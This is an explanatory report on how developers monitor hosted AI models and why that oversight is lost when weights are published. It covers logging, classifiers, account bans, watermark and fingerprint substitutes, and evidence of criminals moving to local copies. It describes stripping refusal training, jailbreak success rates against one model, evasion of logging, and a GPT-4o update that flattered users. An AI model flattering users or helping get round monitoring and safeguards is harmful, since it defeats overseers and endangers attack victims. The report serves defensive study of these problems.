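# Detecting misuse of open-weight AI models that run outside their developers' view

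## Who can watch an AI model being used

An open-weight AI model is one whose learned parameters, usually called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are numbers, hundreds of billions of them in a large model, that the developer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts text well. The trained weights are stored in files that a person can copy like any others. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and anyone with the weights, some widely available software and enough computing power can do it without the developer's help.

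Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, keeps its weights private and offers the models only through servers that it or its cloud partners run. Z.ai and DeepSeek, both Chinese, publish weights for anyone to download. OpenAI keeps its leading ChatGPT models private but has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Open release has benefits. An organisation can run the model on its own premises without sending data to anyone, and can adapt it to a narrow task. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, and no provider can change or withdraw it later.

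The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can use and modify open-weight models without any oversight by the developer. It reports that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Governments also worry about fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and the published models are good enough to make this worry serious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the best of them only four to seven months behind private models in hacking ability (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). The first step in detecting such misuse is to ask which company, if any, holds a record of what the user did, which depends on where the model runs.

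### Four places to run a model

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, it goes to OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI's servers run the model and send back the answer, so the company has the customer's account, the payment details, and the text of both the question and the answer.

The model may instead run on another company's servers, where control over logging depends on whether the model is open-weight. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their clouds by agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy for its most capable systems, applies the same logging rules there as on Anthropic's own platform. With an open-weight model, any hosting company can download the files and sell access, and that company alone decides what to record. The developer receives no usage data unless the host shares it.

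Someone can also rent graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and load the model's weights onto them. The rental company has billing records for the customer and can measure how hard the chips are working. It ordinarily has no record of the prompts, because they go to software that the customer installed. The last option is to run the model on one's own computer, with no outside company involved.

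| Where the model runs | Who might watch | Identity | Payment | Prompts and answers | Resource use | What that party can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Developer | Account details | Yes | Yes, unless the customer has an exemption | Every request | A request, an account, the whole model |
| Another company's servers, private model | Hosting company | Account details | Yes | Depends on the contract | Yes | An account |
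| | Developer | Depends on the contract | Mostly through the host | Yes, where its logging rules apply | Yes | A request, an account, the whole model |
| Another company's servers, open-weight model | Hosting company | Account details | Yes | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes | A request, an account, its own copy |
| | Developer | No | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Rented graphics processors | Rental company | Account details | Yes | Not in an ordinary rental | Hours, chip load, volume of data | The rental |
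| | Developer | No | No | No | No | Nothing |
| User's own machine | Any outside company | No | Only for the hardware, at purchase | No | No | Nothing |

A hosted model runs on servers whose operator can record requests. A local copy is an open-weight model running on hardware that the user controls, whether rented or owned, so no outside company receives the prompts or answers. If the hardware is rented, the rental company still has identity and payment details because it needs to bill its customer.

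A model's size affects how many people can reach the bottom row. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753.3 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3* by the Italian technology firm noze. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill about 750 gigabytes, far more memory than a desktop computer has, so most people who want a local copy will have to rent or buy server hardware. Smaller models don't need such hardware, and people prefer them. The lighter GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, had almost five times as many downloads.

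### How a developer monitors a hosted model

Monitoring starts before the customer sends a prompt. Customers open an account and supply a means of payment, and those who write software also receive an access key, a secret string that identifies the account in each request their program sends. The developer can add a know-your-customer check, which establishes who the customer is before service begins. From then on, the developer keeps two kinds of record. OpenAI's documentation for programmers separates "system data", such as account information, usage statistics and billing, from customer content. By default, OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and the results of automatic checks.

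Most of the checking is automatic, since no staff could read everything. A classifier is a program that scores text for signs of a particular kind of problem. Some classifiers work while the model is answering and can block a reply, and others produce a flag for later review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file with digital signatures of known illegal material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists reports from users.

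Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They need this context because an automatic system can detect a worrying phrase but miss what the person meant by it. For example, a novelist might type the same sentence about poison as someone planning to poison a person. At OpenAI, the reviewer can dismiss the flag, call for a closer look, or decide that the activity breaks the rules or suggests that the user may commit violence.

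A single exchange is often not enough to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks that each look harmless, spread over several sessions and accounts. Checking each request separately and deleting it immediately would miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore began to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, so that investigators and automated systems could compare activity across time and accounts. Linking accounts depends on a central record more than any other part of the procedure does, and it has no equivalent when a thousand people each run a copy at home.

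When reviewers confirm a serious breach, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to catch new ones as they open. Users can appeal. Anthropic does much the same, and banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking in the year to March 2026. OpenAI's investigators assess a small number of cases further, using structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people. Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and other firms where it judges this appropriate, and uses what it learned to improve its classifiers.

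All of this comes from the companies' own accounts. They describe the steps in some detail but don't report the sensitivity of the whole process, meaning the share of truly harmful cases it flags. It is therefore unclear how much misuse hosted monitoring catches, and comparisons with open-weight models shouldn't assume that it catches everything.

### Where hosted monitoring falls short

The largest exception is contractual. Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier keep their data. OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention, which means it does not store prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately, while some serious risks only show across several. OpenAI's remedy, Private Safety Processing,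 automatically analyzes related interactions in storage that the customer controls or has the keys to. OpenAI staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the text.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies in August. The difference has since narrowed, as Anthropic has announced its own version of such a system. Logs can be stored in the customer's cloud account, and alerts can go to the customer's staff with no human review at Anthropic. Until that system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use its newest general models without data retention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic.

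How much this arrangement weakens detection depends on who the wrongdoer is. If a criminal has broken into a bank's OpenAI account, the bank wants to know and can read the full text, so the arrangement may work as well as the old one. If the customer is the wrongdoer, only the customer can read the evidence, and it has a reason to hide it. Two safeguards reduce this problem: customers need approval before they get these terms, and OpenAI reserves the right to retain and read a particular customer's flagged content when it has to investigate a severe risk.

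Resale weakens the record in another way. A company that builds a product on a developer's model may have thousands of users behind one account, but the developer's know-your-customer check directly covers only the company. OpenAI makes customers on its reduced-logging terms responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies. Anthropic allows some products built on Claude to offer the no-retention option to their business customers. The firm that knows who is typing may therefore not be the one able to spot a dangerous pattern.

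When someone uses a stolen access key, the identity record is misleading because the account details point to the victim of the theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which extortionists used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic argues that such thefts are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, which is another reason to keep logs.

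Despite these gaps, the developer, or a company it has a contract with, can still block a request and cut off an account in each case.

### What publication removes

AISI says that monitoring, classifiers and user bans require control over access to the model, and no company has that control over every copy once the weights are public. For example, AISI's researchers put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro through simulated attacks on computer networks without using the developers' own services, so Z.ai and DeepSeek had no traffic to examine. If an unknown customer had run those attacks on a model hosted by its developer, the developer would have had the traffic and a chance to notice.

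The fullest recent treatment is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. The paper puts loss of visibility first among the misuse risks of open release. A developer cannot observe deployments, notice patterns of abuse, trace a harmful act to its source, or learn when someone has altered the model for a malicious purpose.

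The developer also cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. A developer can ask websites to stop offering a file, and AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes this as worthwhile because it slows the spread, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

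After a developer publishes a model's weights, the download count is almost the only usage figure left, and it is a poor measure. GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads on 2 September 2026, but one download might serve a whole company or sit unused on a disk, and the count excludes copies that people pass to each other directly. Z.ai had released the model in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own servers, and finally as full weights. Staging the release allowed it to watch how people used the model until the day it published the weights.

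Safeguards built into a model are copied along with its files. The main one is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but users who hold the weights can remove it cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the experiments, including one from 2023 in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Later experiments also removed such training from a private model, through a service that lets customers customise it, so the weakness is not limited to open-weight models. However, the developer of a hosted model can monitor that service and shut it down. Even harmless customisation can weaken refusals by accident.

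So far, better refusals have not made open-weight models hard to misuse. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a refusal) than other Chinese open-weight models. But it also said that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. AISI reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards barely impeded its tests.

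How many people would go to the trouble is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reasonably notes that many users lack the skill or the motive, which leaves highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from frontier models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because the largest models are expensive to run and modify. Both points apply mainly to the first person who strips a model's safeguards, because others can then download the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models already tuned to disable safeguards. Running a very large model is still expensive for everyone, which is one reason to consider whether use might be detectable through the computing power it requires.

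Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better than other safeguards because the model never learns the material, which leaves less for a later user to recover. AISI and its research partners found this over ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards. However, Casper and colleagues cite a case in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, and nobody has shown how to filter out attack skills in computer security while leaving the closely related defensive ones. Filtering may make a misuser less capable, but it doesn't help the developer detect misuse or learn who is running the model and why.

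### Substitutes for a central record

Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to recover some of the oversight that developers lose when they publish a model's weights. The most studied is the watermark, a statistical signal in a model's output that a detector can find but readers do not notice. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. The common technique uses a secret key to select some words at each step and makes them slightly more likely. A text with unusually many of these words probably came from the model. This works well on a hosted service, where the operator controls the choice of words, but a user running a local copy controls that step and can leave the watermark out.

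The answer to this is to build the signal into the weights. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, alter only the last layer of the network, the table of numbers that turns the model's internal state into a score for each word. The developer publishes the altered model and keeps the original private. To test a passage of T words, the detector compares how likely each word was under the two versions, given the words before it:

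score = (1/T) × sum over all words of log(probability under the marked model ÷ probability under the original)

If the marked model makes the words of a passage 10 percent more likely on average, the score is roughly 0.1. Text without such an increase scores around zero or below. In the experiments, the method caught at least 99 percent of watermarked passages while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unwatermarked ones. It cannot help with models whose unmarked weights are already public. Ordinary text from different sources also scores differently, so a given score does not translate into a firm probability that the model wrote the passage.

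The bigger weakness is that watermarks become harder to detect when people modify open models, which they do constantly and for innocent reasons. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, put a watermark into the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and could detect it in about 98 percent of passages, again at a 1 percent false positive rate. After further training on a subject such as mathematics or German, detection fell to between 15 and 25 percent on that subject and between 28 and 40 percent on others. Blending two models into one, a popular practice that takes little computing power, also removes standard watermarks. Their training method recovers a good part of the detection lost to blending, 25 percentage points on average with one technique. This is a real improvement, but the watermark is still far from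 something an investigator could rely on after a determined person had worked on the model.

Even a watermark that could not be removed would help detect only some kinds of misuse, because somebody has to obtain the text and test it. Propaganda and phishing emails go to strangers, who could test them, but nobody else sees the advice that a person reads in private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that watermarks cannot prevent misuse but do reduce anonymity by connecting content to its source. That seems to overstate the benefit for open-weight models, because the watermark identifies the model and not the person using it. A text traced to GLM-5.3 could have come from anyone who has a copy.

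Fingerprints are meant to recognise a model after someone has altered or renamed it. The method in *AttnDiff* (2026) records how a model distributes its attention over deliberately conflicting inputs, and the resulting signature stays recognisable after retraining, compression and blending. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a signature from the internal activity that accompanies refusals. Fingerprints are therefore more durable than watermarks, although neither fingerprinting method has been tested much against an opponent who tries to erase the signature. Both need access to the inside of the suspect model. A platform that stores uploaded models has that access, as do police with a seized computer, but an investigator who has only a suspicious text does not.

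AISI compares these tools to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a culprit can defeat it with some effort. In 2025, it suggested that the main barrier to adoption was getting distribution platforms to build the tools in. That still looks right for fingerprints, but the 2026 results suggest that watermarking itself is not ready.

Developers and hobbyists publish models on platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. Researchers can search these platforms for derivatives, trace each one to its original, and find variants advertised as not refusing requests. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms, along with companies that run models for others, as the natural place for know-your-customer checks and usage monitoring once the developer is no longer involved. However, searching the platforms misses variants that their makers keep private or share only with friends,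 and modified versions often don't carry over the original's restrictions on use.

The last substitute is to infer how local copies are misused from abuse of comparable hosted models. If investigators at a hosted service find criminals automating a certain kind of fraud, others are probably trying it with downloaded models of similar ability. Companies can share such warnings, and defenders can prepare for the method before they encounter it. Hosted data is a sound basis for inferring what kinds of misuse occur on local copies but a weak one for estimating how much, because hosted services can watch their users, and the people most anxious to avoid that are the most likely to be missing from the data.

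Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that indirect monitoring techniques of this sort, including tracking public derivatives, can reveal classes of misuse but "do not close the visibility gap". They say methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped, even with watermarks and fingerprints. This concession is more credible because Z.ai, a co-author, publishes some of the world's most capable open-weight models and would benefit from a more reassuring conclusion.

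## Estimating how much misuse has moved to local copies

Nobody can count the people who misuse local copies, so an estimate has to start from indirect evidence. Researchers can consider what a wrongdoer would gain and lose by leaving hosted models, then look at what criminals discuss, what people download and which cases investigators publish. A lack of known cases is also evidence, but only to the extent that investigators would have been likely to find any that existed.

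How much misuse has moved to local copies depends on the kind of misuse. For sexual images of children, the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding on altered image generators suggests that much of it has already moved. Many of these generators run on a home computer, and offenders have reason to avoid a service that keeps logs. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and works to get them removed, can count pictures that circulate but not those that someone makes offline and never shares.

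Hacking is harder to judge, because the most useful models are very large and the best of them are private. Most of the published evidence is about hacking.

### How much ability an attacker gives up

A criminal who switches from a hosted model to a local copy gains privacy but gets a less capable model, so the motive to switch is stronger when the difference in capability is smaller. AISI used two kinds of test to estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind hosted ones.

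One test was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could solve the easiest tasks, while the hardest typically require ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best private models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

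The other test was a simulated 32-step break-in at a company with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking.

AISI gives the break-ins less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because a step was too hard or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no staff defending them, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do against a well-guarded company. On the other hand, AISI did not make the special effort that a determined attacker would make to get the best out of the open-weight models.

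CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result. It rated the model equal to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking and to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the private models in hacking than in overall ability.

AISI had measured a wider gap, of six to ten months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But it warned that the narrowing didn't show whether open-weight models would match the much larger jump it saw in April 2026 with two private models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

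Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights on 28 August, according to the German website KIberblick. In the model card, its public description of the model, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the later stage of training that builds skills onto an existing base model. It also says that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. Z.ai had trained the model on security tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so the growth was at least partly deliberate. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

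Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that it could build a complete attack program on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They also cite CAISI, which ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking in its 17 September assessment.

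Anthropic sells the models that did well in that comparison, so it helps to have results from a company that doesn't. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular, a firm that examines the security risks of AI models. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model refused none. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and failed to complete the other ten.

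Irregular also found that when researchers planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often drew on its memory of the original code. Such recall contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on tests built from well-known software may therefore overstate how well a model would find flaws in unfamiliar code. Private models also rely on recall, so this probably distorts absolute scores more than it distorts the gap between private and open-weight models.

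*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3 with private models on a combined index of hacking tests kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, and places it level with the best private models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less well. That work is already useful to an attacker. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each cost about $1,000.

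A half-year gap may also matter less to criminals than to researchers. In the hacking cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which it attributes partly to their safeguards. GLM-5.2 performs like the Opus models of November 2025 and February 2026, so an attacker who was satisfied with those would lose little ability by switching to it. The main drawback would be inconvenience, because of the hardware that a model of this size needs.

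### Whether logging held attackers back

The other half of the motive is to escape the safeguards and logs of a hosted model. Soon after the release of GLM-5.2, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logs had been protecting everyone more than people realised. An attacker on a hosted model had to keep opening fake accounts and word requests so that the model would help, and still left a record. If anyone discovered the attack later, defenders could use that record to learn the attacker's methods, targets and aims.

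Saxe thinks this risk helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task largely by itself. He thinks GLM-5.2 removed the risk because it was the first open-weight model widely accepted as good enough for such tasks. An attacker could retrain it to accept any request and run it privately on eight data-centre processors.

The argument is plausible, but the limited use it explains could have other causes. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, published in July 2026, lists restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics. A criminal whose stolen passwords still work has no pressing need for an AI agent, whether or not its use is logged.

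Some attackers also accepted the risk of exposure. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude at almost every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. Spies have more to lose from exposure than most criminals, but these used a logged service anyway. They then faced the consequence that Saxe describes when Anthropic published an operator's alias, the names of the group's tools and a description of its targets.

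Anthropic's files show that logging did not deter every attacker, but they cannot show how many it did deter, because those attackers never opened an account.

A commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that criminals had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, which were already available, as they had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If fear of logs had been the main obstacle, one might expect more of them to have switched. The commenter suggested two reasons they hadn't, which were that large models are hard to run and that renting access from another company brings back the monitoring. Saxe could fairly answer that V4-Pro did poorly on AISI's long simulated break-in, which is the kind of work he has in mind.

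Saxe is probably right that logging was a real obstacle to attackers and that GLM-5.2 gave capable ones a way to avoid it. He seems to overstate how quickly attackers would change their behaviour when he writes that serious friction had disappeared within two weeks. Eight data-centre processors are a modest purchase for a state or a large criminal group, but not for a lone fraudster.

Saxe also expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight models, as they already sell malicious software and stolen passwords. Many users of an unrestricted model would then rely on a criminal host instead of a local copy. The host might keep logs, and police could seize its servers, so misuse that developers can't see could still leave evidence outside the user's own machine.

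### Signs that criminals are moving

ReliaQuest (2026), a security company that follows criminal forums, reports that members increasingly prefer open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. They complain that the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT keep interrupting their work. They know the open-weight models are weaker but consider them more predictable and like being able to run them privately.

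The timing of ReliaQuest's findings matters for Saxe's argument. They were published on 23 June 2026, a week after the release of GLM-5.2, so they mostly described a shift to older and less capable models. These criminals seem to have left at least as much because of refusals as because of logs. If so, some misuse had moved before open-weight models could manage long attacks, and the people involved were using them for simpler tasks.

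Forum posts are weak evidence of how much misuse has moved to local copies. Members may boast, repeat rumours or recommend a model they have barely used, and skilled groups have little reason to discuss their tools in front of strangers. ReliaQuest's summary also gives no count of posts or users, so it is evidence of the direction of change but not its size.

For *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), ThreatDown, another security company, searched Hugging Face's public listings for model names containing any of five words that advertise a lack of restrictions, such as "uncensored". It found 15,865 uploads. After merging duplicates, it counted 6,644 distinct models, which together had more than 22 million downloads in the 30 days to 4 July 2026.

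The method is clear and repeatable. ThreatDown left out broader search terms that would have caught ordinary models and ones for adult content, which makes the count more conservative. But uploaders chose the labels themselves, and ThreatDown did not test whether the models accept harmful requests. The count also misses unrestricted models with innocent-sounding names.

The larger problem is estimating crimes from downloads. Downloads are a poor measure even of ordinary use, and people want unrestricted models to write fiction, to do security research, or because they dislike being refused. If one download in 10,000 served a criminal purpose, there would be about 2,200 such downloads a month. If it were one in a million, there would be 22. ThreatDown's data are consistent with either rate, so they show that unrestricted models are popular and easy to get, but they provide little evidence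 of how many criminals use them.

The headline figure also does not separate small models from large ones. A small model can write a persuasive scam message but could not carry out the long attacks that AISI simulated, so counts by model size would be more useful to a defender than the total.

### Signs that criminals still use hosted models

However, ThreatDown's own research found that AI services sold to criminals online, including WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox, relied on ordinary technology companies, among them Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google Cloud. The sellers mostly repackage other companies' models and infrastructure. Sellers have presented Xanthorox as self-hosted, which would put it beyond any AI company's view.

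A criminal who claims to run a private model may be saying so only to attract customers, and a customer who believes the claim may sincerely tell a forum that he has stopped using hosted AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models but also sell access to models on their own servers, so an investigator who finds one of their models behind a criminal service has not necessarily found a local copy.

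Some attackers evidently still value hosted models enough to work hard at keeping access to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who use automated systems to register accounts in bulk, abuse free trials, and buy access through intermediaries that hide who they are. Google also examined malicious phone software that sent descriptions of the victim's screen to Google's Gemini model and acted on the answers.

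Anthropic's threat report supports the same conclusion for Claude. Besides the Russian operation, it covers extortion by suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, and cases of fraud, surveillance and propaganda. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so we can't calculate a rate from them. The report covers the nine months ending in August 2026. GLM-5.2 did not exist for most of that period, and the weights of GLM-5.3 became public only in its last days. The report is therefore good evidence that serious attackers still used hosted models in the first half of 2026, but we can infer little from it about what they have done since.

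In July, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models need considerable expertise and computing power. This seems to contradict ReliaQuest, but both could be right. Forum members may prefer open-weight models but still do most of their work on hosted ones because they lack the expertise or computing power to run their own. The two companies may also be watching different criminals.

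All of these publishers have something to sell, and each can observe only some of the misuse.

| Evidence | What it can show about hosted models | What it can show about local copies | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliaQuest on criminal forums | What members say they use | What members say they use | Security software |
| ThreatDown's model count | Nothing | Downloads, but not their purpose | Monitoring of customers' systems for intruders |
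| ThreatDown on criminal services | Which companies supply them | Little, unless the seller runs its own copy | As above |
| Anthropic's threat report | Misuse of Claude that Anthropic caught | Almost nothing | Hosted models |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Misuse of Gemini, and traces left in attacks | Traces left in attacks | Hosted models, cloud computing and security services |
| Walton, in Axios | An analyst's impression | An analyst's impression | Monitoring of customers' systems for intruders |

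Security companies sell the kind of defence that remains when criminals escape the AI companies' control, so they benefit when customers believe this has happened. ThreatDown, for instance, recommends round-the-clock monitoring, which it provides. Anthropic and Google benefit from showing that they catch people who misuse their models. These interests affect which findings a company publicises, but they don't make the findings false.

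### From known cases to a share

Suppose that someone collected every published case of AI-assisted hacking in which investigators had identified the model. The share of local copies among those cases would be too low, because a hosted model leaves records with a company that is looking for abuse. To correct for this, divide the number of known cases of each kind by the chance that such a case becomes known:

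estimated number of cases = known cases ÷ chance that a case becomes known

In an invented collection of 100 known cases of misuse, 95 involve hosted models and 5 involve local copies. If 40 percent of hosted cases become known, about 238 hosted cases occurred. If only 2 percent of local cases become known, 250 local cases occurred, so local copies account for 51 percent of the misuse but only 5 percent of the known cases. If 10 percent of local cases become known, 50 occurred, and the local share falls to 17 percent.

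The estimate therefore depends heavily on the chance of tracing a local case, which nobody has measured. Collecting more reports from AI companies would not help, since those reports could almost never include a local copy. A better sample would come from investigators who start with the victim and have no stake in which model they find. Even this sample would overrepresent hosted models, because malicious software that contacts Gemini reveals which model it uses, while an attacker who plans the whole attack on a private machine may leave the victim with no evidence that identifies the model.

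Hosted models probably accounted for most misuse in long, largely automated attacks until mid-2026, because few open-weight models were good enough. Since then, the published evidence is consistent with local copies accounting for anywhere from a few percent to about half of this misuse. The local share is even less certain for scam messages and simple malicious code, where small models are adequate, and it could already be high.

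### What the lack of a known GLM-5.3 attack would mean

In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This matters to the debate over restricting open-weight releases, because if the model can do what the tests suggest and anyone can download it, one might expect some disaster to have followed.

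How much comfort to take from this depends on how many serious attacks there could have been and on the chance of tracing each one to the model. Call the number of attacks n and the chance of tracing each one p. If the attacks are independent, the chance that investigators trace none of them is:

chance of no traced attack = (1 − p)^n

If there were 20 attacks and each had a 10 percent chance of being traced, the chance of tracing none would be 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Having no known cases would then be somewhat surprising, but far from proof that there were no attacks. Changing either number can give a very different answer.

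| Serious attacks using the model | 2% chance of tracing each | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 59% | 17% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 36% | 8% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |

If each attack has a 10 percent chance of being traced, the lack of a known case makes 30 or more attacks unlikely, because the chance of missing them all would be under 5 percent. If the chance of tracing each attack is 2 percent, the lack of a known case makes only totals of about 150 or more equally unlikely.

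Which column is realistic depends on how often investigators complete four steps: noticing the attack, finding evidence that the attacker used AI, identifying the model and publishing the finding. If the chances of these steps are 80, 50, 40 and 60 percent, the chance of completing all four is about 10 percent. These figures are guesses, but 40 percent looks too high for identifying the model. Google's May report describes an attack program that criminals had almost certainly written with AI, judging by its textbook style and an invented severity score. Google did not think they had used Gemini, and it named no other model. Investigators do better when they recover the attacker's own prompts, as Cisco Talos has done, but that takes luck or a careless attacker. If the chance of identifying the model is 10 percent instead of 40, the overall chance falls to 2.4 percent, and the most likely result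 of 20 attacks is no known cases.

Reporting delays weaken the inference further. Lambert was writing less than ten weeks after the weights became public, and Anthropic's September report included activity from as far back as the previous December. If investigators would eventually trace 10 percent of attacks but had published only half of those findings by October, each attack would have had a 5 percent chance of appearing in a published finding by then. The chance of seeing none of 20 attacks would be 36 percent.

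The formula also treats the attacks as independent, which probably makes the absence of traced attacks look like stronger evidence than it is. Investigators may have no workable way of recognising GLM-5.3, in which case they would miss every attack for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they can trace no attacks and a 50 percent chance that they can trace 20 percent of them. The average is still 10 percent, but the chance of tracing none of 20 attacks rises from about 12 percent to 51 percent.

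If a reader initially thought that zero and 20 serious attacks were equally likely, the absence of any traced attack should still make zero seem more likely. With a 10 percent chance of tracing each attack, the probability of 20 falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent. With a 2 percent chance, it falls only to 40 percent. Lambert's observation is therefore some evidence against a large wave of attacks that investigators could easily have recognised. It is weak evidence against a handful of careful attacks, or against fraud and theft too ordinary to count as grave.

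Lambert's observation may also go out of date at any time. Fasano and colleagues, Irregular and Lee tested what GLM-5.3 can do, but their tests cannot show whether criminals have done it. Anyone who relies on Lambert's point should check recent incident reports for the model's name, and also for attacks in which investigators found signs of AI but could not identify the model. Any of those attacks could have used GLM-5.3 and be missing from the count of zero.

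## Watching purchases and rentals of computing power

A local copy leaves no prompts with any outside company, but it has to run on chips that somebody sold or rented to the user. That transaction is a possible chokepoint, meaning a purchase, service or network that a harmful project must use and whose operator can monitor it. Its usefulness depends on how much hardware a misuser needs. A few sellers could keep track of nearly every user if one copy of a good model filled a warehouse, but checking sales would achieve little if the model ran on a phone.

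### What a seller can learn

A company that sells chips learns who the buyer is, how many chips the buyer wants and where to deliver them. After delivery it usually learns nothing more, and the buyer can resell the chips. A cloud company that rents out chips keeps collecting billing and usage records throughout the rental, and it knows which data centre the chips are in and how much electricity they draw.

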